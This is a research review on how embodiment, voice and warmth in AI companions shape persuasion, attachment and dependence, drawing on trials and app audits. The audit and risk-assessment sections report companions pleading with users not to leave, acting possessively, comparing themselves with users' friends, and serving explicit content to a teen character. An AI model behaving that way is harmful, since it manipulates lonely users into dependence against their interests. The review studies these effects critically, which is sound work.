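Autom had a voice and the computer didn't, so its success can't be attributed to its body alone. Konijn and colleagues cite a more closely matched comparison by Mann and colleagues, in which people followed health instructions more closely from a robot than from a tablet with the same software and voice. A robot's physical presence may therefore affect how closely people follow its advice.

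Whether these findings apply to a face on a phone depends on what people respond to in robots. *The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) reviewed 33 experimental works and separated the effect of a robot having a physical body from the effect of it being in the room. Robots in the room were more persuasive than the same robots on video or virtual characters on a screen, and people saw them more positively. But people responded no differently to a robot on video than to a virtual character.

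Li counted how many results went in each direction but didn't estimate an average effect, so we can't tell from the review how much physical presence matters. The pattern is still a strong reason not to use robot studies as evidence about companion apps. A phone avatar has a visible body but, in Li's sense, no physical presence. Razer's desk hologram is harder to classify because the device sits in front of the user but the character inside it is a projected image.

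Even a physical robot may be unnecessary for some benefits. In *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (2024), 38 students were assigned to do therapy exercises at home over 15 days with a chatbot, worksheets or a robot that ran on a language model. Psychological distress fell significantly in both the robot and worksheet groups. Anxiety dropped during sessions on more days with the robot than with either alternative, so the robot's clearest advantage was in how students felt right after using it.

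### The same body with better manners

FitTrack, an exercise program from MIT in the early 2000s, is a useful contrast because its main comparison varied the agent's social behavior while keeping its body the same. The agent, Laura, was an animated woman with a synthetic voice who served as an exercise adviser. Users talked to her for about ten minutes a day over a month, choosing their replies from menus.

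The researchers randomly assigned 101 adults to a sociable Laura, a businesslike Laura or a version of the program with no agent. The sociable Laura made small talk and jokes, sympathized when users felt unwell, and remembered what they had told her. She also gestured more and appeared to stand closer. The trial therefore isolates the combined effect of these friendly behaviors, some of them physical, but not the effect of having a body.

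On the last day, users could say goodbye with "Bye" or "Take care Laura, I'll miss you." Of those with the sociable Laura, 69 percent chose the warmer farewell, compared with 35 percent of those with the businesslike one. Users with the sociable Laura also had a stronger desire to keep working with her, and three of them pleaded with the researchers to leave the system running.

They rated their bond with her somewhat higher, at 4.64 versus 4.33 on a seven-point scale. The researchers report this difference as significant, although the averages and their spread suggest it was only about a third of a standard deviation. Agreement on goals and tasks hardly differed.

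None of this clearly made people exercise more. In the final stretch of the month, users of the sociable Laura reached the target of 30 minutes' activity on 6.22 days a week, users of the businesslike Laura on 6.25, and people with no agent on 5.32. The advantage over having no agent was not significant. Among the least active participants, those with either Laura met the target on significantly more days than those without her (5.66 versus 3.36). But the researchers chose that subgroup only after finding that many participants were already active, and Laura's users got a daily conversation as well as an animated figure. Two weeks after the program ended, activity had dropped sharply in all three groups.

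Some users also lost motivation once they could predict Laura's scripted answers. A companion that runs on a language model can vary its replies much more, so it may hold people's interest longer, with or without a body.

### What clinical trials say about virtual humans

The broadest summary is a meta-analysis by Chattopadhyay (2020), *Computer-Controlled Virtual Humans in Patient-Facing Systems*, which combined 26 studies with about 1,400 participants on topics ranging from depression to breastfeeding. Virtual humans improved health outcomes and attitudes by an average of 0.17 standard deviations over the alternatives (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who used a virtual human would do better than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 55 percent of the time.

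That interval describes the average effect. The prediction interval, which gives the likely range for the effect in a new, similar study, runs from −0.55 to 0.88, so a particular virtual human could be very helpful, useless or worse than the alternative.

The meta-analysis provides even weaker evidence about the effect of a visible body than about the effect of virtual humans overall. Only five of the 26 studies compared a virtual human with a text chatbot or another conversational agent. Most of the others compared it with something else, such as standard leaflets or a visit to a therapist, so the benefit could come simply from having a conversation. Chattopadhyay concludes that it is too early to tell how much the human appearance contributes.

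*Impact of Conversational and Animation Features of a Mental Health App* (2025) reports a randomized trial in which 209 students used an app for two weeks with a virtual coach that either moved or stayed still. Depression, stress and rumination fell slightly across the whole sample, and animation made no detectable difference to any of them. About 100 students had each type of coach, so the trial could have missed a small effect but probably not a medium one.

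Animation did greatly improve people's ratings of the app. Ease of use and satisfaction averaged 39.9 with the moving coach and 23.4 with the still one, a gap of about 1.7 standard deviations. The gap was even larger for how well the app arranged its information, which is odd because both versions had the same features. Perhaps a talking coach with a frozen, blank face made the whole app seem broken. If so, the result shows the harm of a bad avatar more than the benefit of a good one. The study also can't show whether animation kept people using the app, because the analysis left out anyone who had completed fewer than two modules or hadn't returned the final questionnaire.

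*The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change* (2026) reviews 43 studies. Most used a text chatbot alone, sometimes comparing it with alternatives such as usual care or a virtual human. In one of these trials, 108 stressed students had a mindfulness session with a virtual human, a text chatbot or a human therapist by video, and were then asked to do online homework for four weeks. Students with the virtual human did significantly more homework than those with the human therapist, and engagement with the homework was lowest in the chatbot group. However, the chatbot had no voice, and stress fell in all three groups.

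Text chatbots with no body can also improve adherence. *Artificial intelligence–based chatbots to enhance medication adherence among patients* (2026) describes a trial in which people who received chatbot messages took their statins more reliably than those with usual care, according to pharmacy claims. Pharmacy claims are much better evidence than people's own reports of whether they did their breathing exercises.

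Alliance does not seem to require a body either. According to *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention* (2026), researchers have found alliance with chatbots such as Wysa and Woebot comparable to alliance in face-to-face treatment. *Digital Humans for Depression Assessment and Intervention Support* (2026) attributes good relationships with virtual humans partly to their patience and lack of judgment, which a text chatbot can also offer.

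### From health coaches to companions

Across these trials, an agent's body or friendly manner seems to affect how people feel about it, and perhaps how long they use it, more than whether they follow its advice. People used the weight-loss robot for longer but lost no more weight. They missed the sociable Laura but did not exercise more when she was their coach. Each result has weaknesses, and changes in behavior are harder to detect than warm feelings, but the trials give no good reason to assume that a more engaging companion will be proportionally better at getting people to act on its advice.

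Extra use of a health coach is worthwhile only if it improves health, but extra use may be the whole purpose of a companion, since a company that sells subscriptions benefits whenever users come back. If an avatar made people use a companion for 40 percent longer, as the robot did compared with the computer, it would be a commercial success even if nobody took its advice. The increase could be a concern if it came with emotional dependence.

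Findings about alliance apply less well to companions. In the spider treatment, stronger alliance went with greater improvement afterwards (*r* = 0.31), and agreement on tasks and goals mattered more than the bond. Many companions have no agreed task or goal, only a bond. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2026), a survey, found that people with a stronger alliance used their chatbot more often, though not for longer at a time. But frequent use may make people feel closer to a chatbot, so alliance need not be the cause.

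People in these trials had also chosen the goal the agent was helping them with, which was to lose weight, exercise or feel less stressed. A companion might suggest that a user buy something, stop taking a medicine or see less of a friend. People who ignore a coach's good advice out of laziness might ignore bad advice for the same reason, or they might follow it because it takes less effort than exercising. None of these trials had an agent recommend something against the user's interests, so they can't show whether a body would make people more likely to follow such advice.

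## What controlled trials show about attachment and dependence

Someone can talk to a companion every day without being attached to it, so long use of a weight-loss robot doesn't by itself show that people bonded with it. Attachment is an emotional bond marked by seeking closeness, turning to the partner for comfort, and distress at separation. Emotional dependence means feeling unable to do without the companion, to a degree that can harm the user. Closeness is a feeling of intimacy, which can develop within minutes. Liking a companion means only finding it pleasant or engaging. A habit is a routine that may involve little feeling.

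### What counts as attachment

Attachment theory first described the bond between infants and their caregivers. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) applies criteria from Mary Ainsworth, one of the theory's founders, to relationships with machines. By these criteria, a person has an emotional bond with a partner if the relationship lasts, no one else could take the partner's place, the partner matters emotionally, the person wants to stay in contact, and an unwanted separation causes distress. The bond is an attachment only if the person also turns to the partner for comfort and security (a "safe haven") and gains enough confidence from the partner to explore (a "secure base").

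Khan and Blagrove argue that robot researchers often report attachment when people have only liked a robot, trusted it or spent a long time with it. Time spent together is an especially poor sign of attachment. In the first study to follow infants as they formed attachments, infants didn't reliably choose the person who did most of their routine care. Khan and Blagrove also point out that researchers can't show that someone prefers a particular partner without offering an alternative. If an experiment has only one robot, the people who enjoy its company might have enjoyed any robot's.

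De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that people's relationships with AI companions already qualify as attachments, because users stay close to their companions, grieve when they change, turn to them for comfort and gain confidence from them. In one survey, Replika users rated themselves closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. In another, they expected to mourn losing it more than any other technology, though less than a pet. They didn't expect to be noticeably more disappointed than they would be over the other technologies, so the mourning they expected seems to be more than annoyance.

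But De Freitas acknowledges that the evidence for a secure base is the weakest of the four, and Ainsworth's criteria require one. Some users seem to have a strong emotional bond with their companion, but it may not be attachment in the full sense. The people in these surveys had also chosen Replika and kept using it, so they may be quite unlike an average person who tries a companion for a month.

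De Freitas lists seven features that make something a strong target for attachment or care: it responds to the person, seems empathetic, is always available, seems sentient, validates feelings, doesn't judge, and can appear to need care. A text-only companion can have all seven, although a face might make it seem more sentient.

Researchers try to separate these feelings from mere use with questionnaires. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) asks users whether they turn to their companion for things "including comfort and assurance", which is close to the idea of a safe haven. Two other questions, which are closer to dependence, are whether users spend more time with it than they intended and whether they would become restless or irritable if someone prohibited them from using it. Researchers usually measure closeness and liking with ratings after a conversation, and can measure habit by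 checking who keeps using the companion after the study ends.

### A daily user and an occasional one

A man might chat with a companion for twenty minutes every evening on the train, out of habit and because he finds it entertaining. He isn't attached to it, because if the company shut it down, he would download a different one and wouldn't be upset. But the company sees only his minutes and messages, so to them he would look like one of its most devoted customers.

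A hypothetical user opens her companion about twice a month, after a bad day at the hospital where her mother is a patient. She has done this for three years and would grieve if an update changed its personality. She uses it too little for questions about overuse to identify her, but she has an emotional bond with this particular companion and uses it as a safe haven. She would be attached in Ainsworth's sense if it also gave her the confidence to get on with the rest of her life.

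She isn't emotionally dependent either, if she can cope with a bad day when the service is down. The man on the train could become dependent without growing any fonder of his companion, if he could no longer fall asleep without talking to it. A trial that measured only time spent would misclassify both of them.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The most cited trial on this subject makes this distinction between time and feelings, but its first version mixed them up in the analysis. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice. They also assigned each person to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, problematic use, and emotional dependence, which included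 both distress at being separated from the chatbot and feeling a need for it. Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, after adjustment for time spent. The advantage faded among heavy users. The abstract of the revised paper, now titled *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the experimental conditions on any of the four outcomes. It reports instead that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version of the chatbot they had.

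The revised abstract is the better guide to the effects of voice. Participants spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with the text version, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Because the trial assigned versions at random, they probably caused much of this difference. Time spent is therefore an outcome of the trial, and adjusting for it can mislead for the reasons given at the start of the report.

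Here it is even possible to work out the direction of the error. In a simple regression that adjusts for minutes,

adjusted difference = raw difference − *b* × (difference in average minutes)

where *b* is how much higher people score on dependence for each extra minute a day, among those with the same version. Suppose that voice has no effect on dependence, so the raw difference is zero. Heavier users scored worse, so *b* is positive. The engaging-voice group used the chatbot for 1.81 minutes longer than the text group, which makes the adjusted difference −1.81 × *b*. If *b* were 0.05 points, for example, the engaging voice would appear to lower dependence by 0.09 points and the neutral voice by 0.06, though neither did anything.

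The extra minutes may not mean more conversation, because listening to a reply usually takes longer than reading it. Fang and colleagues don't explain in their revised abstract why the voice result disappeared, but this error would produce the pattern they first reported.

The revised result is good evidence against a medium-sized effect of voice on dependence, at least at about five minutes of use a day. The trial had about 327 people per mode of communication. By the formula used earlier for *Future You*, that gives it an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations between two modes, before any correction for multiple tests. People who spend hours with a companion might respond differently.

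The link between heavy use and worse outcomes is much harder to interpret, because nobody assigned people to use the chatbot heavily. Lonely people may have talked to it for longer. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) point out in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that the ChatGPT trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of use left people more or less lonely than they would otherwise have been.

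Most importantly, no participant in the MIT and OpenAI trial saw a character, so the results cover only the change from text to voice. If a later trial found that people became more dependent on a talking avatar than on text, these results would be some reason to doubt that the voice alone was responsible.

### Closeness from text alone

Text can create closeness quickly, even without a proper conversation. In experiments by Kleinert and colleagues, 492 students spent 15 minutes answering set questions and reading a partner's prewritten answers. Real students had written some of these answers in a laboratory, and Google's PaLM 2 model had generated the others in February 2024, in the character of six invented students. The answers could include personal details but could not respond to anything the participant wrote.

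People still felt closer to their partner afterwards. On emotional questions, the AI created more closeness than human partners did, apparently because it revealed more about itself. Participants who were told their partner was an AI wrote shorter answers. Unlike the partners in these experiments, an actual companion can respond to what people say, so the experiments may understate how much closeness text can create in 15 minutes.

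These results don't show that text creates attachment, though. The researchers measured closeness immediately after a single session, so participants had no time to miss the partner or turn to it on a bad day. All the participants were university students aged 18 to 35, paired with a partner of their own gender, and people in psychotherapy or with mental health problems couldn't take part. The sample therefore leaves out many of the people who might be most likely to depend on a companion.

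Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 American adults to text with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, long enough for a bond to form. Replika had no significant overall effect on participants' loneliness, social health or relationships. With about 90 people per group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the trial could have missed smaller benefits or harms.

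People who attributed more human qualities to Replika also reported that it had a greater impact on their social lives. The impact score measured how far their answers were from "neutral" in either direction, so a greater impact could be helpful or harmful. Because people rated both Replika's human qualities and its impact in the same surveys, the link doesn't show that seeing Replika as more human caused the impact.

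Participants communicated with Replika by text, but the app also offers an animated avatar. Because the trial didn't vary the avatar, the results can't be attributed specifically to either the text or the avatar.

The benefits of text companions seem to be short-lived. De Freitas describes experiments in which talking to one relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube videos. Participants felt this relief each day for a week, but it didn't build up over time. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week study of 296 new university students in which only texting with another student helped. A supportive chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal.

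De Freitas objects that the students in the human pairs had first met briefly in person, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Both are fair criticisms of the comparison with humans, though the earlier meeting doesn't explain why the chatbot did no better than a journal. If a companion relieves loneliness only for a short while, lonely users have good reason to keep returning, which could look like attachment in a usage log.

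### Liking it less and missing it more

The most detailed evidence on how feelings change over weeks comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They wanted to vary how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship with the user without changing its other abilities, so they found a direction in the internal activity of the language model Llama-3.1-70B that corresponded to relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, expressing emotion and showing personal interest in the user. Adding some of that direction as the model wrote made its replies warmer, and subtracting some made them colder and more formal.

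Each of 2,028 British adults was randomly assigned one of five versions of an AI, from very cold to very warm, and talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The conversations were about either emotional and personal matters or British politics. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. The last row gives results at the end of the month, and the other rows give averages over the whole month.

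| Rating (0 to 100) | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 |
| Likeable | 5.4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 |
| Relying on the AI | 2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | 2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

The moderately warm version did best on most of these measures, and the very warm one put some people off. An untested possibility is that a friendly animated face has an effect similar to extra warmth. If so, it might increase attachment to a reserved companion but do nothing for a very warm one, or even make it less appealing.

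The changes over time matter more for judging short experiments. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had tired of the warm versions and partly because they had grown to like the cold ones. Feelings of connection also declined, but sadness at the end of conversations increased, especially with the warm versions and in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access.

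Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between "liking" and "wanting", an idea from addiction research. They also looked for it in behavior by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end of the study, and 44 percent did so. Those participants had reported more sadness at separation than the rest (65.6 versus 35.9), which suggests that they were not only being polite.

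However, people were no more likely overall to say goodbye to the warm versions than to the cold ones (*p* = .387), because the coldest version also got many goodbyes. After a month, people were about twice as likely to say goodbye as people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once. But people weren't randomly assigned to the long or short study, so time may not fully explain the difference.

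Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down. About 23 percent liked the AI less over the month but felt sadder about leaving it, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. They estimate that talking to a warm version instead of a cold one raises the share of people who show this pattern by about four percentage points, or one more person in every 23 (*p* = .025 in a one-sided test). Most of the people with the pattern would therefore have shown it with a cold version too.

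These changes are weak evidence of dependency, because a person could feel slightly sadder and less amused each week about losing the AI and still give it up without difficulty. A month of daily conversation with a warmer chatbot made people want it a little more, but had no detectable effect on their emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, 95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). Kirk and colleagues changed only how the AI behaved, and this was enough to change how people felt about losing it.

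### Imagining a companion in the room

The study that seems to give the clearest warning about embodiment did not test living with an embodied companion. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes two experiments that Gupta, Saxena and Kataria published in *Psychology & Marketing*. In the first, 167 students read a scenario about a chatbot that was either emotionally intelligent or fairly robotic. Those who read about the emotionally intelligent one reported more closeness to it, better psychological wellbeing and worse social wellbeing.

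The second experiment, with 350 students, added augmented reality. Some students imagined texting the chatbot, while others watched a video demonstration and imagined the chatbot sitting beside them in their room. With an emotionally intelligent chatbot, the augmented-reality version led to more closeness, a bigger improvement in psychological wellbeing, and a steeper drop in the wish for offline relationships than text did.

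In both experiments, the students rated the wellbeing they *expected* to have after a conversation with the companion, without ever using it. Petrova explains this in an earlier article on the same research, *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties*. That title goes well beyond the findings, because the experiments didn't follow anyone's actual friendships.

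The experiment is better evidence of how people think an embodied companion would affect them than of how it does. People can be wrong about how a product will affect them, and a student who has just imagined a very understanding friend on the sofa may find it natural to say that other friends would matter less. Watching a video could also have made the augmented-reality scenario more vivid than the text one, regardless of what the video showed. Even if the students' predictions were accurate, the experiment couldn't separate the effect of giving the companion a visible body from the effect of placing it in the user's own room.

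### The trial that is missing

No randomized trial lasting several weeks appears to have compared the same AI companion with and without a visible body. The closest studies mostly come from health care. The first experiment by Konijn and colleagues compared a therapy website with and without a picture of a character, but it had only three sessions in a week and didn't measure attachment. The FitTrack trial lasted a month and included a group with no agent, but that group also had no conversations. In the two-week trial of a mental health app, everyone saw the coach, and only its movement varied.

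In *Human cues in eHealth to promote lifestyle change*, 121 people followed an exercise program with a text-based agent. The researchers varied how human its messages looked and, separately, how sociable their content was. Neither change affected people's working alliance with the agent. People who received the more human-looking messages replied on fewer days than the others (*p* < .001). This counts against the assumption that human-like visual details always keep people coming back, although changing how a message looks is very different from showing a body.

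Research with older people hints at more favorable effects. *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults*, a systematic review, includes a 2024 study by Jones in which loneliness fell more among people with a video-based voice assistant than among those with an audio-only one (median change of −0.45 versus −0.15). But a video assistant can show photographs, recipes or a caller's face, so this isn't evidence that an animated character reduces loneliness. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, a meta-analysis, found signs that physical robots might relieve loneliness somewhat more than other agents, but it treats that comparison as exploratory and concludes that it is still unclear which features make an agent feel like a companion.

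Short experiments can't fill this gap, and they could be wrong in either direction. If the appeal of a face wears off, as the appeal of a warm manner did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a ten-minute session with an avatar will overestimate how much people like it in the long run. But sadness at separation grew over the month, so the same session could underestimate how much people would miss the avatar. In the single-session study, warmth had no detectable effect on who said goodbye or who wanted an AI companion a month later. An equally short avatar experiment could also find no effect, even if the avatar mattered a great deal to people who had used it for much longer.

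A long trial would also have to be large, because serious dependence may affect only a minority of users. Suppose a face raised the share of people with the "like it less, miss it more" pattern from 21 to 25 percent, roughly the increase Kirk and colleagues estimated for warmth. A trial would need about 1,700 people with the face and 1,700 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The sustainability experiment, which used four avatars, had 576 people in total.

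## How users bond with companions that have bodies and with those that do not

Since no long trial has compared the same companion with and without a body, most evidence about lasting relationships comes from people who picked their own companions. It includes product tests, interviews, and posts users wrote after an update changed a companion they cared about. This evidence can show that people bond with companions that have no body, but it is much worse at showing what a body adds, because companies usually sell bodies together with other features.

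### What comes with Ani

Grok's Ani combines a moving body with a flirtatious persona, an emotionally expressive voice and "strange jazzy music" in the background, according to Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok's new companion feature*. Euronews (2025) reported that Ani also had an "affection system", in which the user's conversational choices affected whether she blushed or sent a heart. An adult mode added lingerie and more provocative dialogue. Euronews got at least part of its description by asking Grok, which may not be a reliable source on its own features.

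Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) is better evidence, because the organization's testers used the app themselves between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that users could raise a companion's relationship level by spending time talking to it and doing things it "likes". Keeping up a "streak" unlocked clothing for the character. The app sent notifications inviting users to continue their conversations, including sexual ones. Companions also acted possessively and compared themselves with users' real friends. The assessment covers Grok's companions as a group, so Ani may not have had all of these features.

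Some of them may also have changed since January. The company now calls itself SpaceXSI, and the page with its *Terms of Service* (2026), updated in October, describes Grok in one line as a chatbot with voice chat, image and video generation, and search. That line doesn't mention companions, but it is too short to show whether Ani, the levels or the streaks still exist.

The table lists the features from these accounts and the least that a company would need to offer each one.

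| Feature | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Gestures and blushing | An animated figure |
| Clothing to unlock | A picture of the character |
| Expressive voice | Speech |
| Relationship levels and streaks | A record of what the user does |
| Invitations to come back | Notifications |
| Flirting, possessiveness and erotic role-play | Words |

Only the first two rows require a visible character. A text-only companion could have all the rest, and could even describe itself blushing. Clothing connects the body to the reward system, because an outfit unlocked by a streak is a reward only if the user can see the character wearing it. Streaks could also unlock rewards that don't need a visible character.

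Sexual content makes it especially hard to isolate the effect of Ani's body. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) cites a report that sexual and other adult uses account for "well over half" of Grok's traffic. That figure covers all of Grok, so it can't be used to determine how people use Ani. But if many of Ani's users come for erotic role-play, their attachment could have more to do with that than with the animation. A companion can also produce sexual content without having a seductive body. Common Sense Media found that Good Rudi, a red panda intended for teenagers, began replying in the adult companions' voices and with explicit content during long conversations.

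### Five companion apps

Many of Ani's features are common in other companion apps. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) audited five popular ones: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. For each app, a researcher followed a script that included signing up, exploring the features, paying for a subscription and going through the steps to cancel it. The researcher also left the app alone for 4 hours and then 25 hours to see what notifications it sent. Pairs of researchers then annotated recordings of most of the process.

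The researchers recorded 276 dark patterns, which are interface designs that benefit the company at the user's expense by manipulating choices or information. A typical example was a large subscribe button next to a tiny "X" for declining. Replika, Linky and Paradot all gave users virtual money for opening the app each day and had levels for the user's relationship with a character. These designs do not require the companion to have a body.

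The audit also counted 171 examples of anthropomorphic design. The most common type, with 61 examples, suggested that the character had internal states such as emotions or hunger. Another 46 presented it as able to act in the physical world, such as by going out for coffee with the user. The language model generated 84 of the examples, 67 were part of the interface, and 20 were hard to classify. So about half of the examples were in the characters' messages, and a company could remove every picture without losing them.

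The researchers also told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply." Nomi had no games, levels or shop, so an app can make leaving feel unkind without an elaborate reward system. Replika asked why they wanted to cancel. Paradot replied only with a picture of the character's expressionless face, which may have been a malfunction.

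Some apps use the companion's body to sell. Replika shows its avatar in the background of subscription screens, and the character expresses pleasure when the user buys something for it. Apps also sell changes to a character's appearance, and in Paradot white skin cost more than any other skin tone.

The audit gives some reason to distinguish embodiment from sexual content. Replika, which displays an animated character in a furnished room, had no annotations for objectification or erotica. Linky had 24 of the 32 of these annotations, although users could customize its characters less than those in any other app. But much of Linky's erotic material was pictures of women, which are a simple form of visual embodiment.

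These numbers are counts of how often the researchers noticed something, so they don't measure how much it affects people. A single plea not to leave might influence a lonely user more than twenty badly designed buttons. Rauh and colleagues also tested the apps as new users, so they couldn't observe what happens after months of conversation.

### Seventeen users imagine a body

Chen and colleagues recruited 17 Reddit users who already had close AI companions and asked what it would be like to see their companion around them through mixed-reality glasses. Twelve described their companion as a close friend and five as a romantic partner. For three weeks, participants kept a diary of everyday situations in which they talked to their companion or would have liked to. Many sent photographs of the places where they imagined it.

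The researchers used generative AI to add the companion to these photographs, then interviewed each participant for about an hour. Participants therefore responded to pictures of an imagined future and never lived with the bodies they described. Eight used Replika and one used Ani, so those participants may have had some experience with an avatar on a phone.

Participants thought a body could be both supportive and intrusive. One man said that a companion occupying space near him would make him "feel more accountable". But a woman who was happy to message her companion from the bathtub never wanted its 3D body in the bathroom. Another participant preferred only a voice while he was cooking, because watching a character could make him burn the food. These objections apply less to an avatar on a phone, because the user can put the phone down.

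Participants also disagreed about whether a definite appearance helped. A body could make a companion easier to understand, since it could point at things or show an expression. But one Replika user said that with a fully embodied companion, "my mind doesn't fill in the gaps" as it can with a voice. The participant who used Ani worried that a body might have only a few movements, such as spinning or waving, whereas a voice left the rest to the imagination. Both comments fit Walther's hyperpersonal model.

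Some participants expected a body to strengthen the bond. One said that switching to another AI might "feel a bit like cheating". Another thought that an AI with only a voice would keep reminding people that it wasn't human, while an embodied one might convince them that they no longer needed human help. But the interviewers had asked how embodiment might "intensify or transform" the risks of companionship, so it isn't surprising that people thought of ways it could. The study helps identify possible effects, but it can't show how common or strong they would be.

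### Falling in love with text

Six of the 17 participants used only general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. One of them, a woman over 65, described the relationship as romantic. Her case and at least one other suggest that a companion can inspire love without a body.

*We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes a 44-year-old woman from Massachusetts who goes by Vera. She began using AI in 2023 for small tasks, such as calculating the calories in her dogs' food. She later found Anthropic's Claude personable and intuitive, and in November 2025 she and a customized version of it, called Theodore, declared their love for each other. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she told Tait, "it just kind of happened." Vera communicates with Theodore only by text.

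Theodore describes himself as 38, with dark hair, a strong jaw and brown eyes that turn amber-gold in some lights. Tait also interviewed Rob, a software engineer whose AI girlfriend, Lani, describes herself as pale and freckled. Rob built the system that runs Lani, and they sometimes talk by voice while he is driving, when he could hardly look at an avatar.

Some users of faceless assistants also make pictures of them. One woman in the study by Chen and colleagues, who used five general-purpose assistants, generated her own images of her companion because she didn't want the researchers to alter her photographs with AI. The study required pictures, though, so she might not have made them otherwise. Users don't always want a human face. The woman who described a romantic relationship imagined her companion as a ball of blue flames that pulsated when it talked.

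One interpretation is that people want a companion to have an appearance, so they invent one if the company doesn't supply it. If so, a ready-made avatar might only save them that effort. It might even be worse than what they would invent, since participants in Brandt and Wang's experiment felt more rapport with an avatar they had designed than with one they had picked from a list.

The portrait may instead be a result of the bond. People who have fallen in love with a chatbot may start to wonder what it looks like, just as they might with a human pen pal. Tait doesn't report when Theodore got his strong-jawed face, so Vera's story fits either interpretation. To find out which came first, researchers could ask users when they first pictured their companion and how close they already felt to it.

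The faces users imagine also complicate comparisons between embodied and text-only companions. If text users have a clear mental picture of their companion, the comparison is between a face the company designed and one the user imagined. A finding of no difference could then mean that both faces work equally well, rather than that faces don't matter.

An invented appearance also has the practical advantage that the user can take it elsewhere. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that users try to preserve a companion through model updates by instructing the model how to behave or by moving the companion to another platform. Vera could probably take a written description of Theodore with her, but someone attached to Ani can't take the animated character out of Grok. A company-controlled body could therefore make a companion harder to leave without making the user fonder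 of it, though none of these studies tested this.

### When an update changes a companion

Users' reactions to updates can also show what they are attached to. If they grieve when an update changes how their companion talks but leaves its body the same, the body can't be the only thing that matters to them.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could access sexual content. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), Replika then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, and companions that had flirted back now replied "let's change the subject". Some users described this as sexual rejection and heartbreak, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In March, the company let people who had joined before February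 restore their old companions.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Some users found the new model colder, though ChatGPT had no body that could have changed. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a study in which Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analyzed 1,482 posts from a campaign to bring GPT-4o back. Users wrote about losing the model much as people write about a friend who has died. But these posts came from people who were already protesting, so they can't show how common such grief was.

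*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a larger study in which De Freitas and his co-authors compared both updates. They analyzed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each one.

| Measure | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

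The share of negative posts rose by 25 percentage points for Replika and 13 for ChatGPT. Replika's avatar may not explain this difference, because the two cases differed in many other ways. Replika is explicitly designed for intimate relationships, while many people on the ChatGPT forum presumably wanted help with code or homework. Replika's change was abrupt, whereas OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance. Replika also removed a sexual feature that people had paid for, which would annoy customers even if they had no emotional attachment to their companion.

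In both cases, the grief followed a change in conversation. De Freitas and colleagues describe no change to Replika's avatar in the February update, so users could feel that a companion was gone even though its avatar was still there. The Debrief's *She Was and Is Pregnant with My Babies*, about people in romantic relationships with Replika, also reports emotional breakdowns after an update changed how companions behaved.

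De Freitas and colleagues explain such reactions through identity continuity, the sense that a companion is still the same individual. They cite research in which people judged whether someone was still the same person mostly by deep traits, such as morality, personality and memory, and less by surface attributes. If users judge companions the same way, replacing a companion's face should upset them less than replacing its personality.

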